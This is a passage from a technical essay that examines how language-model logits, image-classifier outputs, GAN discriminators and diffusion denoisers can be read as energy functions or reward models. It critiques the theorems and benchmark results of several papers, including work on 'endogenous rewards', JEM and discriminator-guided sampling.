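To find the matching next-token model, we work backwards. The logits for the second token are its rewards, 0 and 0 after A, and 3 and 0 after B. The value is $\ln 2=0.69$ after A and $\ln(e^3+1)=3.05$ after B. Adding these values to the first token's rewards gives first-token logits of 1.69 for A and 3.05 for B. The softmax of these gives A a probability of 0.205, which is the combined probability of AA and AB. Using only the immediate rewards would have given A a probability of 0.73.

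Subtraction converts logits back to rewards. The first token A gets $1.69-0.69=1$, and B gets $3.05-3.05=0$. This takes one subtraction per token, whereas converting rewards to logits requires summing over every possible continuation, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with length.

The bijection is exact in function space, where the logits and rewards can be any tables of numbers with one entry for each token in each state. In one direction, every language model has an energy function, namely minus its log-probability. This is true even of a model with random weights, so we learn little about trained models from it. In the other direction, suitable logits exist for every energy function, but a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) may not be able to represent them, and training may not find them. Blondel and colleagues also show an optimum-only equivalence,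 in which the two kinds of model have the same lowest possible log loss and the bijection matches up their optima.

For imperfect logits they prove a bound. If $q^*$ are the logits that match an energy function exactly, $q$ are the model's logits and $T$ is the maximum length, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most

$$2T\max_{s,a}\,|q^*(s,a)-q(s,a)|.$$

At 500 tokens, a maximum logit error of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality guarantees something only when the divergence is below 2 nats, which requires every logit error to be below 0.002. The maximum is taken over every token in every context that could follow the prompt, including gibberish. The bound can also be very pessimistic. For example, adding 1 to every logit raises the bound by up to 1,000 nats without changing any probability.

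A known approximation theorem implies that, for any error target, some transformer meets it if its internal representations can grow with the vocabulary. To study what happens during training, Blondel and colleagues used synthetic languages small enough to sum over every response. They trained an ordinary transformer to predict the next token, and an energy-based one that could read the whole response at once. Both approached the same minimum loss, as the equivalence theorem predicts. Their loss curves also stayed close throughout training, which doesn't follow from the theorem. The trained next-token model's logits matched the optimal energy function after conversion. This is good evidence that ordinary training can reach the equivalence when a network can fit the whole distribution, though real text is far from that case.

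### Does a trained transformer look ahead?

The value $V(s)$ sums over all the ways a text could continue, so logits that include it depend on what could come later in the text. In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Blondel and colleagues write that a perfect next-word predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance".

Correct next-token probabilities reflect what comes later because the training text does, so they aren't evidence that a network works through possible continuations before it writes. In the two-token example, a perfect model starts with A 20.5 percent of the time because 20.5 percent of the responses in its data start with A. A network can learn this frequency by counting first tokens, without computing anything about the second token.

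Counting isn't enough to choose the first step of a new puzzle when that step depends on the solution. It also isn't enough in reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, where the optimum is an energy-based model and the best first token depends on rewards many tokens later. A network that did well on new cases like these would need some way to obtain the values. But the theorem covers only networks that have reached the optimum, so it can't establish that a particular network obtains them.

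Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the logits have to combine the immediate reward with a possibly very complicated value, and that the network must compute both from the text so far. Their equivalence also ignores optimization and approximation errors. They discuss Bachmann and Nagarajan's (2024) argument that next-token training is inherently short-sighted and leads to planning failures. They reply that the training objective can't be at fault, because a model at its global minimum does look ahead, so the failures must come from not reaching that minimum. This seems right, but it means that experiments are needed to find out whether any actual model looks ahead.

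*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks inside the network for neurons that predict value, defined as the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current point. It presents the soft-optimal equations as motivation, not proof. That caution is justified, because this chance of success is a different quantity from the $V(s)$ computed from the logits, and the two need not agree in a trained model. Other theorists assume optimality. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, treat an instruction-tuned model as the exact KL-penalized optimum and derive from that how it behaves under repeated self-correction.

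### A reward model inside every language model

The strongest claim of this kind comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general reward model, which developers can use without collecting preferences. Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which observes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. One such method chooses $Q$ to maximize the sum, over all tokens in the expert's text, of

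$$Q(s,a)-\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

If $Q$ stands for the logits, this is the log-probability of the token. The two training objectives are the same formula, so logits that minimize the log loss also solve the inverse problem. Li and colleagues then extract what they call the endogenous reward:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Summing over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ cancels the intermediate values, as before:

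$$\hat r(x,y)=\ln\pi(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

For any weights, the endogenous reward of a whole response is exactly its log-probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt. So of two responses to the same prompt, the one the model is more likely to write gets the higher reward. The claim about a hidden reward model therefore reduces to the claim that more probable responses are better.

Two consequences of this reward cast doubt on that claim. First, every extra token lowers the log-probability, so the reward favours short responses. Second, reinforcement learning on this reward with the entropy bonus leaves the model unchanged, because the model is already the soft optimum. Li and colleagues drop the bonus in their analysis, which makes the best policy always write the single most probable response. Adding a small KL penalty barely changes this. With the weight of 0.01 from their experiment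 and the original model as reference, the optimum raises every probability to the power of 101 before normalizing, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes about $10^{30}$ times as likely.

### Token rewards that the data don't determine

The probabilities determine the total reward of a response (up to the constant for the prompt), but not how that reward is divided among the tokens. In the two-token example, the logits after B were 3 and 0. Changing them to 0 and −3 leaves every probability the same and lowers the value after B from 3.05 to 0.05. The reward for starting with B then becomes $3.05-0.05=3$, and the reward for choosing A next becomes 0. This moves all 3 points for BA from the second token to the first, although no generated text could distinguish the two models.

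Adding $c(s)$ to every logit in state $s$ raises the reward of the token chosen there by $c(s)$ and lowers the reward of the token before it by the same amount. Suitable shifts can give the tokens of a response any rewards that add up to the right total. The log loss does not constrain these shifts, so their values in a trained model presumably reflect its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO does not constrain them either.

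Researchers who want token rewards therefore have to add a convention. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which derives the same link between fine-tuning and inverse Q-learning, chooses a baseline and rewards each token relative to it. The coloured tokens in the salary example used the reference model as a baseline, so logit shifts can't affect them. But in the theory, the resulting log-ratio is $r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$, which measures how much the token improved the prospects of the whole response. This differs from the token's own reward and is arguably more useful.

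### The error bound and the expert

Li and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward predicts preferences accurately if the language model is accurate enough. Let $\pi_E$ be the expert who wrote the text, $H$ the length of the responses and $\varepsilon$ the worst error in log-probability,

$$\varepsilon=\max_{s,a}\,|\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)|.$$

With a temperature of 1, the predicted chance that one response beats another is then within $H\varepsilon/2$ of the true chance. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at 500 tokens the bound rules nothing out once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.004. A model that gives a token a probability of 0.502 instead of 0.500 has an error that large, and $\varepsilon$ is the worst case over all tokens in all contexts. Log loss barely constrains errors on rare tokens, so no real language model is likely to get $\varepsilon$ close to 0.004, let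 alone below it.

Using typical errors instead of the worst one doesn't make the guarantee useful. An excess loss of 0.02 nats per token adds up to an average log-probability error of 10 nats over 500 tokens. The proof divides the combined error on the two responses by four, which gives about 5. The prediction could still be good if the errors on the two responses cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

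A second theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward at order $H^2\varepsilon$ for the base model and order $H\varepsilon$ after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. These are upper bounds, so the trained policy could still have the larger shortfall. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that such training is effective, although Li and colleagues describe it as proof.

Both theorems depend on a premise about where text comes from, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states as an assumption that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. More exactly, the expert must choose each response with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its true reward. Every distribution meets this condition if the reward is defined as its own log-probability. The premise therefore restricts the data only if the reward must also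 be the one people care about. In that case, a response that is about 2.7 times as likely as another must be one point better.

Much text doesn't fit the premise. A popular misconception can be more common than its correction, and a routine answer more common than an excellent one. If half of all writers say "yes" and a tenth say "certainly", the premise implies that "yes" is 1.6 points better. The premise is more reasonable for carefully written fine-tuning data, where the writers were at least trying to give good answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for outputs that match its learned patterns but are false or harmful. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the same reward in *LC-ERD*, but object that it measures statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction.

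### Benchmark results

Likelihood could still be a useful reward even if the theorems don't guarantee it. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned rather than trained only to predict text. They compared the endogenous reward with three ways of prompting the same model for a judgment, and with explicit reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

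| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Asking whether a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Asking which response is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Asking for a score from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 44.2 |
| Skywork 8B, explicit | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
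| Nemotron 340B, explicit | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |

A training-free score that matches a dedicated reward model is impressive, but the result depends on the chat column. On the other three domains, the endogenous reward averages 67.0 and the Skywork model 70.3. The chat part has only 129 prompts, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how its creators made the worse responses: they took an answer written by GPT-4o and inserted factual errors. Text that a language model wrote naturally will tend to be more probable than the same text after someone has tampered with it, so this test suits a likelihood score unusually well. (The baseline that gives scores from 1 to 10 is also a weak opponent. It does far worse than guessing on code, probably because ties count as errors.)

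The score in the table also differs from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks by 7 percent per token to a minimum of 0.03. In a response of 500 tokens, the first 49 have slightly more total weight than the other 451. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the logit levels that training does not determine.

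The discount may matter a great deal. Without it, the endogenous reward ranks responses exactly as plain probability does, and plain probability was only 45 to 54 percent accurate for the four DPO models in the original RM-Bench tests. Those models were older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the discount's effect, but it gives no reason to credit the theorem with the 70.2 result.

Other tests show that the score changes with instructions. On a dataset with different preferences for four professional domains, Li and colleagues gave the model a description of each domain in turn. With the academic description, accuracy was 76.9 percent on academic preferences and 52.6 percent on entertainment preferences. With the entertainment description, the figures were 30.4 and 72.1 percent. The model's probabilities changed with its prompt, as expected, and this could be useful to anyone who needs a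 reward for a specialized style. On a broader benchmark of user preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for asking the same model which response was better.

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, and it improved on each one. They compared it only with the original model, although sampling from that model at a lower temperature would also favour its more probable responses. The token weights in the reward here shrank by 5 percent per token with no minimum, so a token 300 places into a solution had a weight of about $2\times10^{-7}$. The final answer of a long solution therefore had almost no effect on the solution's reward. In the paper's example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained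 model wrote a clear solution. Much of the gain may have come from such improvements in form.

No independent group seems to have repeated the RM-Bench experiment. The closest thing to a replication is a style benchmark by Zhou and Li, and Li also worked on the original paper. With the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, the endogenous reward picked the right response in 61.3 percent of pairs, while asking the model whether each response was good reached 66.8 percent. On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward had done better of the two. The explicit Skywork model that it had narrowly beaten on RM-Bench scored 64.7 percent. Zhou and Li used discounted log-probabilities without the value terms, so logit shifts can't have affected their result. However, the discounting puts about 97 percent of the weight on the first 50 tokens, and the responses are usually hundreds of tokens long.

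## Classifiers and GAN discriminators read as energy functions

A language model gives every response a probability, so it has an energy function for responses whether or not training went well. An image classifier gives probabilities only to labels, and its output isn't meant to describe how common an image is. Grathwohl and colleagues nevertheless derive an energy function for images from the classifier's logits.

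### How logits define an energy

Let $z_y(x)$ be the logit for label $y$ on image $x$. Grathwohl and colleagues treat it as the negative energy of the image and label together, and then sum over the labels:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\ln\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}.$$

The constant $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_y(x)}$ over every label and every possible image, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for all images. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives back the ordinary softmax, so the construction is an exact identity.

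A classifier with logits of 2 and 0 on one photograph and 7 and 5 on another gives the first label a probability of 88 percent in both cases. The energies are −2.13 and −7.13, so if they described the data distribution, the second photograph would be $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as the first.

Ordinary training gives no reason to believe this, because the classification loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. A perfect classifier can have any energy function. For any probability density $q(x)$, adding $\ln q(x)+E(x)$ to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the energy from $E(x)$ to $-\ln q(x)$. Two perfect classifiers of cats and dogs can therefore make the same predictions even if one's energy describes the training photographs and the other's describes television static. DPO's implicit reward has a stronger justification, since it at least matches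 people's preferences at the optimum (if the other conditions hold).

A more modest interpretation, in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), avoids the problem by treating a classifier as an energy function over labels, with a separate normalizing constant for each input. Any term that depends only on the input then cancels out. The energies imply how common an image is only if one replaces these constants with a single constant for all images.

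### What ordinary training does to the energy

Gradient descent still has to leave the logits at some level, and the gradient that Dai and Du derive shows which. For each class $k$, the gradient for the last layer's weights is the network's features multiplied by $p(k\mid x)-1$ if $k$ is the correct label and by $p(k\mid x)$ otherwise. These multipliers add up to zero over the classes, so a plain gradient step never changes the sum of the classes' weights. If the last layer starts at zero, the logits for every input average zero throughout training. With $K$ classes, the energy then satisfies

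$$-E(x)=-\frac1K\sum_k\ln p(k\mid x)=\ln K+\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Under these conditions the energy depends only on how lopsided the class probabilities are. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an energy of −0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has −2.31. An ambiguous photograph gets the higher energy, however common such photographs are. (Real networks usually start from small random weights, and many optimizers rescale the gradient, so the average logit can drift away from zero and vary between inputs.)

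Such an energy can still be useful. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) showed that the energy of ordinary classifiers detects inputs unlike the training data better than their highest probability does. The energy doesn't have to represent a density for this; it only has to be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Networks often produce smaller logits on unfamiliar images, and the energy may reflect this better because it keeps falling as the logits grow, while the highest probability levels off near 1.

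An experiment by Grathwohl and colleagues suggests where reading a classifier as an energy function would fail. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until a classifier was more than 90 percent sure that it was a car. For an ordinary classifier, the result still looked like unstructured noise. An energy that follows the classifier's confidence would be low for such images, as if they resembled the training data.

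### Training the energy as well

Grathwohl and colleagues don't rely on ordinary training to produce a good energy. They split the log-probability of an image and its label into two parts,

$$\ln p(x,y)=\ln p(y\mid x)+\ln p(x),$$

and train both. The first part is the usual classification loss. For the second, each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model itself. At the optimum of this combined loss, the energy equals $-\ln p(x)$ plus a constant, so the extra training turns an arbitrary interpretation into an optimum-only equivalence. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

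Sampling is the hard part. Their procedure, called Langevin dynamics, starts from noise and repeatedly moves the image in the direction that lowers its energy, with a small random disturbance each time:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x)+\text{noise}.$$

In theory the noise should have variance $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ should shrink over a very long run. Grathwohl and colleagues used $\alpha=2$ and 20 moves per training step. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, but the correct value was $\sqrt2$, about 140 times as large. They acknowledge that this common shortcut isn't a valid sampler.

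The trained model, JEM, classified 92.9 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A standard network of the same design reached 95.8 percent, but most of that difference comes from batch normalization, which JEM was trained without. Ordinary training without batch normalization reached 93.6 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, JEM lost two points of accuracy but was almost perfectly calibrated, whereas the ordinary classifier was badly overconfident.

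JEM also generated images, though the abstract's description of them as "rivaling" recent GANs is generous. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier recognizes the images confidently and they cover many classes, was 8.76, compared with 8.59 for a leading GAN of the time. But the 8.76 came from the tenth of the samples that JEM itself classified most confidently, and the score without this selection was about 7.8. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, another standard measure, where lower is better, JEM scored 38.4 and the GAN 25.5.

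The tests on unfamiliar images give more direct evidence of whether the energy is useful. The table shows the percent chance that a random CIFAR-10 test image scores as more familiar than a random image from another source, where guessing would give 50.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Blended CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density from Glow, a generative model | 5 | 55 | 57 | 51 |
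| Density from JEM | 67 | 67 | 75 | 65 |
| Highest class probability, JEM | 89 | 87 | 79 | 75 |
| Highest class probability, ordinary classifier | 93 | 85 | 62 | 77 |
| Flatness of the density, JEM | 83 | 82 | 79 | 78 |

JEM's density beat Glow's everywhere, but an ordinary classifier's highest probability beat JEM's density on three of the four tests. The extra training made the energy meaningful in theory without making it the best detector. (Grathwohl and colleagues didn't include the ordinary classifier's own energy, so the table doesn't test the method of Liu and colleagues.)

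Glow's result on house numbers shows that density is not the same as familiarity. Glow computes an exact, normalized density, yet 95 percent of the time it gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs it had trained on. An accurate density could do something similar. In 1,000 trials of the event with probability 0.7, the most probable record is the one in which it happens every time, but anyone who saw that record would rightly be suspicious. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore also scored images by how flat the density is around them, on the theory that real data are unlikely to lie at an isolated peak. For JEM, this score worked better than the density itself on all four tests.

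### Instability

The models regularly diverged during training. Occasionally the sampler produced an image with an energy far above the average, and that image dominated the gradient. Grathwohl and colleagues tried limiting the gradients, limiting the energies and ignoring such images, but each of these either failed or made the model worse. They mostly restarted from a saved copy with a different random seed. That worked less well late in training, so they doubled the number of sampling moves to 40. Each move takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier.

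To save compute, they continued sampling from stored images instead of starting afresh each time. On CIFAR-10, this made recently started samples almost always look like frogs and old ones almost always look like cars. A sampler that had settled on the model's distribution would produce the same mixture at any age, so the energy function had evidently adapted to the sampler's shortcuts.

Dai and Du explain the general problem with such shortcuts, which is that the gradient differs from the likelihood gradient whenever the training samples don't come from the model's true distribution. Short runs also rarely visit low-energy regions far from the data, so training rarely corrects the energy there. Because $Z$ is unknown, Grathwohl and colleagues couldn't check the likelihood, and they note that it can be hard to verify that the model is learning at all. The theorem about the optimum is correct,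 but nobody can measure how far a particular JEM is from that optimum.

### The optimal discriminator

The classifier in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is much more closely related to a density. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The classifier, called the discriminator, receives both real and generated images and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. The discriminator trains on log loss, and the generator trains to increase $D(G(z))$.

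Write $p_d(x)$ for the density of real images and $p_g(x)$ for that of generated ones. If the mixture is half and half, the discriminator's expected loss at $x$ is proportional to

$$-p_d(x)\ln D(x)-p_g(x)\ln\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

This has the same form as the loss for the event with probability 0.7. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_d(x)}{p_d(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

If images like $x$ turn up seven times among the real ones for every three times among the generated ones, the best output is 0.7. The logit of the optimal discriminator is $d(x)=\ln\frac{p_d(x)}{p_g(x)}$, so

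$$p_d(x)=p_g(x)\,e^{d(x)}.$$

Che and colleagues base their paper on this equation. For any discriminator, $p_g(x)e^{d(x)}$ is exactly an energy-based model once normalized. This model matches the real data if the discriminator is optimal for the current generator. This equivalence requires less than most because the generator doesn't have to be good, but the generator must be able to produce everything in the data.

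Suppose the real images are 50 percent cats, 30 percent dogs and 20 percent birds, and the generator makes too many cats and no birds.

| | Real share | Generated share | Optimal $D$ | Factor $e^{d}$ | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 62.5% |
| Dogs | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Birds | 20% | 0% | 1 | infinite | 0% |

The correction restores the five-to-three ratio of cats to dogs, but it can't bring back the birds, because the generator gives them zero probability and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. This failure, called mode dropping, is common in GANs. Che and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to the generator's output formally satisfies the theorem's condition. In practice, the noise helps only with images that are slightly off, since such a small change won't turn a cat into a bird.

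### Sampling with the discriminator's help

Two obstacles prevent anyone from sampling the corrected distribution directly. The density $p_g(x)$ is unknown, because a generator produces images without computing their probabilities, and sampling pixel by pixel is very slow. Che and colleagues avoid both by working with the generator's random input $z$. One could draw $z$ as usual, generate the image and keep it with a probability proportional to $e^{d(G(z))}$. The inputs that survive follow an energy-based model of their own, with energy

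$$E(z)=-\ln p_0(z)-d(G(z)),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution from which the generator normally draws $z$. Both terms are easy to compute, and Langevin dynamics can move $z$ toward better images instead of just rejecting bad ones. Che and colleagues prove that if $z$ follows this distribution and the discriminator is optimal, the images $G(z)$ follow the distribution of the real data.

Che and colleagues applied the method to an existing GAN trained on CIFAR-10, without further training, and its Inception Score rose from 8.22 to 9.09. In a smaller test on data with 25 separate clusters in a plane, the share of samples close to a cluster's centre rose from 70 to 98 percent, compared with 90 percent for simple rejection. The average number of clusters found was 24.8 both before and after the correction, so the gain came from better samples within clusters the generator already covered. Che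 and colleagues describe the result as less mode dropping, which the unchanged cluster count doesn't show.

These gains are good evidence that the discriminator contains information the generator hasn't used. They are weaker evidence that the discriminator is near its optimum, because a rough correction also helps. If the discriminator in the example gave cats 0.45 instead of 0.42, the corrected share of cats would be 66 percent, which is closer to 62.5 than the original 70. The 25-cluster experiment used a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator has a different loss and doesn't output a log-ratio of densities even when perfectly trained. Che and colleagues argue that their formula still applies approximately.

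The GAN has another optimum, where the generator is perfect too. Then $p_g=p_d$ everywhere, so the optimal discriminator outputs one half for every image, its logit is zero, and the correction does nothing. The discriminator is therefore useful as an energy function only while the generator is imperfect. Even an optimal discriminator only compares the real data with one particular generator, so it isn't a general judge of how realistic an image is. It would give an ordinary photograph of a cat a low score if that generator produced such photographs too often.

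### Counting the images a GAN can make

Near this full equilibrium, one would expect the generator to match the data. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a probe for this based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. If a generator makes $N$ different images with equal probability, the chance that a batch of $s$ contains a duplicate is about

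$$1-e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

The chance reaches one half when $N\approx0.72\,s^2$, though Arora and Zhang use the rounder figure of $s^2$. Exact duplicates don't occur because a generator's output varies continuously. Arora and Zhang therefore had a computer pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked by eye whether any pair was essentially the same picture.

They trained several GANs on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For two of them, a batch of 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that each could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, or about 115,000 by the exact formula, which is fewer than the training set contains. A third design, which also learns to map images back to random inputs, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often. That suggests up to a million distinct faces, still far less variety than real faces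 have. The duplicated faces were not copies of training photographs, so the generators hadn't simply memorized the data.

On CIFAR-10 they tested a GAN separately on each class. They needed batches of 500 to find duplicate aeroplanes or ships, but batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs. That suggests the GAN produces about 2,500 distinct cars, while the dataset contains 6,000. This GAN had an Inception Score of 8.59, the best on CIFAR-10 at the time. A GAN can therefore score highly and still severely lack variety within a class, so Che and colleagues' increase to 9.09 doesn't establish that their corrected samples match the data.

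Arora and Zhang discuss the probe's limits. If a generator made one image 10 percent of the time and otherwise had unlimited variety, most batches of 20 would contain a duplicate, and the estimate of its variety would be far too low. But such a generator would also be wrong about the data. Missed duplicates make the estimate too high, so the true variety may be lower than estimated. The method doesn't work on blurry images, and the GANs they tested date from 2017 or earlier, so the numbers don't carry over to later models.

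These results are consistent with the theorem about the optimal discriminator, which assumes unlimited capacity. With enough capacity, a discriminator could memorize 160,000 faces and reject every one of them. Arora and others had already shown that a generator with only about $n\ln n/\epsilon^2$ different images can fool a discriminator of size $n$ to within $\epsilon$ of the optimal training objective. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator and kept everything else fixed, the estimated variety grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but it fits the theory well.

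### A nearly perfect game with the wrong distribution

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that no discriminator of practical size is large enough, in general, to ensure that the generator learns the real distribution. The analysis uses the population objective, so the result isn't due to a lack of training data. It allows every discriminator whose size, depth and sensitivity to its input grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. Under a cryptographic assumption, the paper proves that some simple generators produce a distribution far from the real one, even though any such discriminator can distinguish the two only by a margin that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of inputs.

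The Wasserstein distance between the generated and real images is roughly the average distance one would have to move the generated images to turn them into real ones. It stays above a fixed constant however large the problem becomes. The theorem covers any target distribution that a simple network can generate and that isn't concentrated on a few points, so it applies even when a perfect generator exists.

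The idea comes from pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short string of random bits into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. A pseudorandom generator that turns 1,000 random bits into 2,000 can produce at most $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible strings. Counting the strings near each output shows that a typical random string differs from every output in at least 10 percent of its bits, so the two distributions are far apart. A discriminator with a list of all the outputs could easily tell the two distributions apart, but the list would have about $10^{301}$ entries. If the pseudorandom generator is secure, a discriminator of practical size can do little better than chance, because it is itself an efficient test.

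In that situation, the best feasible discriminator outputs about one half for every input, as it would at the true equilibrium. Che and colleagues' correction would then leave the samples unchanged, even though the generator is badly wrong. An output of one half everywhere means that this discriminator can't correct the samples further, either because the generator is perfect or because the discriminator is too limited to detect its errors.

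The theorem proves that such bad generators exist, but not that training ever finds one. Random-looking bit strings are also unusual data, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to continuous distributions, including the outputs of random networks. To check the theory, they built a generator from a standard pseudorandom candidate and trained a neural network to distinguish its output from uniform random bits. The network failed, as the theory predicts, though a failure of ordinary training doesn't prove that no discriminator could succeed.

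### Does the assumption still stand?

The word "probably" in the title refers to the cryptographic assumption that *local* pseudorandom generators exist. In a local generator, each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, and a seed of $m$ bits produces at least $m^c$ output bits for some $c>1$. Because of this locality, a small neural network can compute each output bit. With an ordinary pseudorandom generator, the image generator might have to be far more sensitive to its input than the discriminators are allowed to be, which would make the comparison less fair.

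Nobody has proved the assumption, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. As evidence, Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms can't break a candidate pseudorandom generator by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. The generator computes each output bit by applying the same fixed rule to a few randomly chosen seed bits.

Researchers have since broken some versions. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks on Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, recovered a seed in 71 hours on 14 processor cores. This matters to anyone using a generator of that size. But the assumption is about how the difficulty grows with size, and breaking a generator of one size doesn't show that the difficulty grows only polynomially.

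Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, have a result that comes closer to the assumption. They study Goldreich's construction with a prominent rule that adds up half of the chosen bits, modulo 2, and flips the result if most of the other half are ones. Cryptographers had conjectured that this is secure whenever the choices of seed bits are well spread out, so that small groups of output bits share few seed bits. Hair and Sahai construct well-spread choices for which a polynomial-time test recognizes the output. But the test exploits the special structure of those choices. For random choices, which Chen and colleagues use, Hair and Sahai still conjecture that the generator is hard to distinguish from random, and they base a new encryption scheme on that conjecture. (Their conjecture allows a test a modest advantage, so it is weaker in this respect than what Chen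 and colleagues need.)

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't appear to affect the assumption either. The assumption rules out only polynomial-size attacks, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the new algorithms for logic problems as only slightly subexponential.

The assumption therefore still stood in early December 2026, but it was less certain than in 2022 because AI systems have been finding unexpected algorithms quickly. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes an Anthropic result from late November that could in theory solve some of the puzzles intended to protect data from quantum computers. Breaking one local generator would not refute the assumption, which requires only that some secure one exists. If every local generator turned out to be breakable, Chen and colleagues' proof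 would lose its premise, and we would again not know whether polynomial-size discriminators can force a generator to learn the data.

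## Diffusion models read as scores, energies and classifiers

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. They are trained only to remove noise from images, which requires neither a second network nor the fragile sampling that made JEM diverge. A perfect noise remover would determine the whole data distribution, so researchers have interpreted the same trained network as a score, an energy function and a classifier.

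### From removing noise to the score

A denoiser $f$ is a network that estimates a clean image $x$ from $y$, a copy of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel. Training minimizes the average squared error $\lVert x-f(y)\rVert^2$. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, so the best denoiser is $f^*(y)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$, the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by how probable each one is given $y$. If the noise is strong, many images could have produced $y$, and their average is blurry.

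The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. It points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. To connect it with denoising, write the density of noisy images as

$$p_\sigma(y)=\int g_\sigma(y-x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $g_\sigma$ is the bell curve of the noise. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to $y$ multiplies it by $(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Doing this inside the integral and dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ leaves an average over the clean images that could have produced $y$:

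$$\nabla\ln p_\sigma(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

For example, suppose an "image" is a single pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, and $y=0.7$. By Bayes' theorem, the pixel was 1 with probability 0.777, so the best estimate is 0.777 and the score is $0.077/0.16\approx0.48$. The score is positive because values slightly above 0.7 are more probable. To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps while lowering $\sigma$.

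One can compute $(f(y)-y)/\sigma^2$ for any network, but it equals the score only if the denoiser is optimal. Fortunately, this equivalence weakens gradually. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_f)\le\int_0^\infty\big(\mathrm{MSE}_\sigma(f)-\mathrm{MSE}_\sigma(f^*)\big)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma,$$

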